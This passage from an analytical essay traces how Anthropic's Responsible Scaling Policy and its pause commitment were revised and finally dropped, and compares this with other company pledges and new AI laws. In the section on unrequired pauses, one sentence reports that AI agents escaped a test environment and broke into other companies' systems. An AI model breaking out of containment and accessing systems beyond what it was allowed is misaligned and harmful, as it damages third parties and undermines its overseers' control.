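These results show that an industry can adopt a code widely and keep it for years while its members do no better than outsiders. King and Lenox blamed the lack of sanctions, and the AI commitments have none either. The AI commitments may attract different companies, since Anthropic wrote its policy before anyone required one, while Responsible Care attracted heavy polluters. Nobody can repeat the test for AI yet, because no law requires all developers to report a common measure of danger the way factories report emissions.

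### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic based its policy on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2, which covered models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but don't yet threaten a catastrophe. A model would reach level 3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help.

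Anthropic had to have each level's safeguards ready before a model reached that level. For example, if tests during training showed a model approaching level 3 and the company could not yet stop criminals from stealing the weights, it would have to halt training until it could. More generally, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling" of its models, hold back new ones, or both, whenever safety work fell behind.

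In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic welcomed British interest in such policies and called the pause commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its own. It also said it was adopting the policy unilaterally.

Anthropic wrote in a footnote that if other companies' models already posed a catastrophic risk, that did "not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The purpose was to avoid a race to the bottom, in which each company excuses its own risks by pointing to someone else's. According to Williams and Freund, the one exception was that the company might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe.

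### Revisions before version 3.0

Anthropic loosened its promise before ending it. After the first year, it reviewed its own compliance and found a few lapses, which it published with version 2.0 in October 2024 (Anthropic, 2026). One set of tests had finished three days late, and some had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The new version allowed six months between rounds of testing instead of three. Anthropic's main lesson from applying the rule was that it should be more flexible.

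Version 2.0 also widened the exception, which no longer required a reckless rival to be on the brink of causing disaster. Under the clause, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protection. If it did, it would have to admit the overall risk publicly and press the US government for regulation.

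OpenAI adopted a similar exception in April 2025, when it revised its framework to allow weaker requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI took the idea from Anthropic, the exception spread from one company to another, as the original commitment had.

In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each new safety level before building models at the level below. In May, the month its level 3 safeguards took effect, it stopped requiring level 3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee acting for a spy agency. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

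By February 2026 Anthropic was close to one of the thresholds, which covered models able to do the work of a junior AI researcher. Reaching it would have obliged the company to explain in detail how it had reduced the risk that a model was pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Version 3.0, which removed the threshold, took effect two weeks later.

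### What version 3.0 changed

| Subject | Version 1.0, September 2023 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards fall behind abilities | "we commit to pause the scaling" | A promise to delay only if Anthropic clearly leads, or if all close rivals have strong safeguards |
| Competitors | Their models are no excuse | The company "cannot commit" to the strictest measures "unilaterally" |
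| Future safety levels | Tests defined one level ahead | No fixed list of controls for future models |
| Goals for safety work | Requirements for each level | A public roadmap of goals that are "not hard commitments" |
| Overall risk | No regular report | A risk report every three to six months |
| Outside review | No public review of the company's overall risk | Public review of some risk reports |

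Anthropic's risk reports cover its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. In each report, Anthropic must give its reasons for carrying on, including whether it relies on the argument that other companies' models are as dangerous. If that argument is a major part of its reasoning, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body Anthropic set up to help govern the company.

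Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires outside review only when a model can compress two years of AI progress into one and the published report leaves out too much for an outsider to judge it. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic and must be free to criticise it. In April 2026 Anthropic let the trust request reviews and approve the reviewers, which made outside review somewhat more likely.

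Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in use. Version 3.1, also from April, added that the company can still pause whenever it sees fit. This does not replace the old promise, since a company can pause without having promised anything.

The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy must propose any change, and the board must approve it in consultation with the trust. This takes more people than a judge needs to withdraw an order, but they are all part of the company's structure, and the trust cannot veto the text.

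### The cost of stopping alone

Anthropic's main reason for the change is a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all held back but each does better by carrying on. Suppose two evenly matched developers are deciding whether to pause. A company that pauses alone loses business worth 20 to its rival. Each company that carries on raises the chance of a disaster by 5 percentage points, and a disaster would cost each company 200, so every pause is worth 10 to each company.

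A company that pauses alone loses 10 overall, while its rival gains 30. If both pause, neither loses business and each gains 20. But each company is 10 better off carrying on, whatever its rival does, so neither pauses. If the business at stake rises from 20 to 40, a company that pauses alone loses 30 instead of 10.

Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stopped, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research, which could make the world less safe. If so, even a company that cared nothing for profit should refuse to stop alone. The disagreement is about whether one developer's pause would lower or raise the total risk, and Anthropic offers no estimate. Williams and Freund suggest that a pause could lower it by showing governments that a leading company took the danger seriously enough to give up money.

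The faster a company is progressing, the more it gives up by keeping a promise to stop. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (November 2026) reported METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that rate, a six-week pause gives up as much progress as a twelve-week pause would have a year earlier. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

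The usual remedy is a conditional promise, in which each company stops if the others do. Anthropic retained two such promises. It will delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay one if all competitors with such models can show strong safeguards and its own are weaker.

Neither condition will be easy to meet. If five rivals had such models and Anthropic had an 80 percent chance of getting convincing evidence about each, it would have only a 33 percent chance of getting it about all five, assuming the chances are independent. One secretive company is enough to release Anthropic from this promise. The other promise, which depends on Anthropic having a lead, applies mainly when it would lose little by stopping.

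Companies have since asked governments to solve the problem. In June 2026 Anthropic argued that a pause by one developer would only change who leads (Quartz, 2026). It said a credible slowdown would need several leading developers in different countries, each able to check that the others had stopped. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build tools for a slowdown. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reported that the signers said "intense competitive pressure" prevented any developer from slowing down alone.

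### Pauses that no promise required

Developers have nevertheless paused or delayed training on their own. OpenAI paused training in July 2026 after its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into at least two other companies' systems, Axios reported. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and longer if its safety work had not advanced enough. He said no particular incident had prompted the decision.

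*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei on two earlier delays. Anthropic had held back the general release of new models until it could improve the software that detects misuse, and had limited its own staff's use of another model while it strengthened monitoring. It also gave outside evaluators, including METR, access to its models similar to what its employees had.

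Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading on 19 November, rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. Prices move for many reasons, and one day's rise doesn't measure how many customers a company might lose over a year. But it is some evidence that a short, announced delay does less harm to a company than the argument about competition implies. Shareholders might react very differently to a pause with no end date, which the 2023 policy could have required.

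These delays also make it harder to say how much the old promise mattered. Anthropic never paused training because of the promise while it was in force, but nine months after dropping it, the company delayed training. Either it would have delayed anyway, or criticism for dropping the promise helped persuade it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but argues that companies must slow down enough to proceed safely. He proposes a law with five elements, including compulsory testing and limits on pace, and describes Anthropic's measures as first steps towards following it voluntarily.

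### The critics

People who had relied on the 2023 promise felt misled. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI companies, argues that Anthropic broke promises that others had relied on when making decisions, including whether to work there. He quotes the commentator Oliver Habryka, who recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast. He also quotes an employee who in 2023 dismissed a critic who doubted that the conditions for a pause were clear.

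Habryka nevertheless thinks Anthropic was right to give up the old policy, which he calls unworkable. He says the company should never have published it. Mowshowitz regrets the loss of the commitments, though he would rather the company withdraw them openly than break them quietly later. He thinks a company that withdraws a promise, even for good reasons, should still face consequences for having made it. He expects others to take future commitments less seriously, including any that governments might want to build on.

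The company's defenders point out that the policy always allowed for revision and had an exception for competitors from the start. The exception is a weak defence for the first version, where it covered only an extreme emergency, and a better one for version 2.0, although few outsiders seem to have understood how much that version's clause allowed. Williams and Freund were negative about version 3.0 at first, but the risk reports made them more positive. They still worry that Anthropic sets its own goals and grades its own progress, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments without publishing more in return.

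In November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a broad coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers write that the company is racing to build self-improving AI while warning of the dangers, that it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and that it "is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had joined the coalition. The signers include Nate Soares, who leads an institute devoted to the dangers of advanced AI, Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of faster AI development, and, according to Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026), Nobel and Turing prize winners.

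Anthropic published its reasons for version 3.0 on the day of the change, so "quietly" does not describe it well. The word better fits the narrowing of May 2025, which Anthropic made by amending a footnote, though it recorded the change in a public log. Amodei partly confirms the signers' broader complaint that a reputation for safety brings money and staff. He writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that rivals became interested in the practice once candidates told them this.

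The damage to Anthropic's reputation seems to have cost it little money. Nine months after dropping its best-known promise, Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest initial share sale on record. Nobody knows how much it would have raised had it kept the promise, but the sale would do little to discourage a rival from dropping a similar one.

### Google's weapons pledge and a promise that held

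Google published its AI principles in 2018, after employees protested against a military contract. The principles listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google removed the list in February 2025. In a company blog post, senior executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis described a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead.

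Google's pledge had lasted more than six years, over twice as long as Anthropic's promise to pause. Google gave up little business by keeping the pledge while its defence ambitions were small, but more as governments began buying AI. Several rivals already sold AI to armed forces, so by 2025 the pledge's main effect was to keep Google out of that market.

Anthropic kept to another part of its 2023 policy. In May 2025 it applied the level 3 safeguards to a new model, although it could not establish that the model had crossed the threshold. The most important safeguards were programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.0 of the policy commits the company to keep protections at least this strong whatever its competitors do.

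Unlike the promise to pause, the commitment to safeguards had detailed requirements, and Anthropic found that it could meet them at reasonable cost. Its engineers had also built the screening programs by then, an investment of the kind that helps a rule last, whereas no staff or equipment depended on a pause that had never happened.

As a group, company safety frameworks have held up less well than state AI laws. Companies had published 12 by late 2025, with a combined age of roughly 26 years, and two of them, Anthropic's and OpenAI's, are known to have loosened a promise about holding back. That is almost 8 percent a year, compared with about 0.7 percent for state laws. The company rate is very uncertain because it rests on two cases, and nobody seems to have checked every revision of the other ten.

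### Learning, competition or show

Anthropic says it rewrote the policy based on what it had learned. According to its review, the policy's main success was pushing the company to build stronger safeguards, but the danger thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high. A long laboratory trial also gave unclear results, and more powerful models were available before such studies finished.

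Anthropic gave a fuller account of how its own rule had worked than any other body in this history, but that account does not explain every part of the decision. Ambiguous thresholds are a reason to write better tests or to act earlier, and dropping the commitment to pause does neither. Anthropic also never paused under the rule, so it had no experience of a pause to learn from.

Anthropic also cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible". But RAND published that report in May 2024, five months before the company renewed its commitments in version 2.0. The differences by 2026 were the political climate and how close the company's models were to the thresholds.

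Williams and Freund give another reason, this one based on experience with the rule. Crossing a high threshold would have triggered costly safeguards or a pause, so the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one. That incentive could have made the company's reports less honest.

Competition explains the timing better. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and Anthropic wrote the same argument into the policy. Anthropic said it was concerned about losing influence over safety, while critics suspect that it feared losing sales. Either motive would lead to the same decision at the same time, unless Anthropic had a long, clear lead, which a company concerned mainly with safety should be willing to use for that purpose. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace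 the Frontier?* that Anthropic is already winning the race, and that the larger question is whether the industry should regulate itself at all.

Symbolic politics is part of the explanation. Theorists of legitimacy would expect a company to adopt a policy that investors, recruits and officials regard as proper, and to leave its most demanding parts vague. Anthropic left the safeguards for level 4 and above undefined in 2023, and they were still largely undefined in 2026. But the requirements for level 3 were specific, and Anthropic spent money and effort to meet them, which would have been unnecessary if the policy had been written only for show.

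Anthropic's pause promise seems to have been sincere for some of the people who described it and convenient for the company. It brought credibility from the first day and would not have constrained the company until a model neared a threshold before its safeguards were ready. Colorado's AI act also drew praise at its signing and ended shortly before companies had to comply. The similarity supports the prediction that rules are most at risk just before they bind, although Anthropic chose its own moment and lobbyists did not have to persuade it.

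### What passed into law

Lawmakers mostly adopted the parts of these frameworks about publishing. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to publish a framework and report safety incidents. The European Union's AI Act makes developers of the most capable models assess and reduce serious risks. Companies can sign its code of practice to show that they comply, and the code calls for a written framework and a safety report on each model. Williams and Freund found Anthropic's new risk reports broadly consistent with what California and the EU code expect companies to submit.

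Anthropic can still rewrite its policy, but the law now requires it to publish one. The law also covers companies that never made a voluntary promise, if their models are large enough. Companies would still have to publish a framework even if they all withdrew their current ones, which a study of the promises alone would miss.

No American law contains the promise to pause. New York's legislature came closest with a ban on releasing dangerous models, which it later gave up in negotiations with the governor. The EU code goes further, because a company that signs it agrees to proceed with a model only if it judges the serious risks acceptable. As under the Seoul commitments, the company sets the criteria and makes the first judgement, but a regulator can question both.

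By Anthropic's own reasoning, there is a stronger case for legally requiring pauses than for legally requiring publication. A company can publish a safety framework whatever its rivals do, but if it pauses alone, it may lose business to less careful ones. A law that bound every developer would remove most of that disadvantage, at least within one country.

Lawmakers probably chose to require publication because it costs companies little and is easy to check, since an official can see whether a framework exists. To order a pause, the official would have to know that a model was too dangerous, and Anthropic's own scientists often could not tell, even with full access to their models. A company could cite the same uncertainty to challenge a pause in court.

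Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported in autumn 2026 that the White House was considering whether to make its accord binding. Amodei now supports a law that would block the training or release of models above certain thresholds unless safeguards had improved to match, and suggests that a federal centre for AI standards could decide when a pause was warranted. Williams and Freund had argued in the spring that Anthropic's reasoning obliged it to push harder for this kind of regulation. Such a law would restore much of what the company dropped in February, but someone other than the company would decide when to stop.
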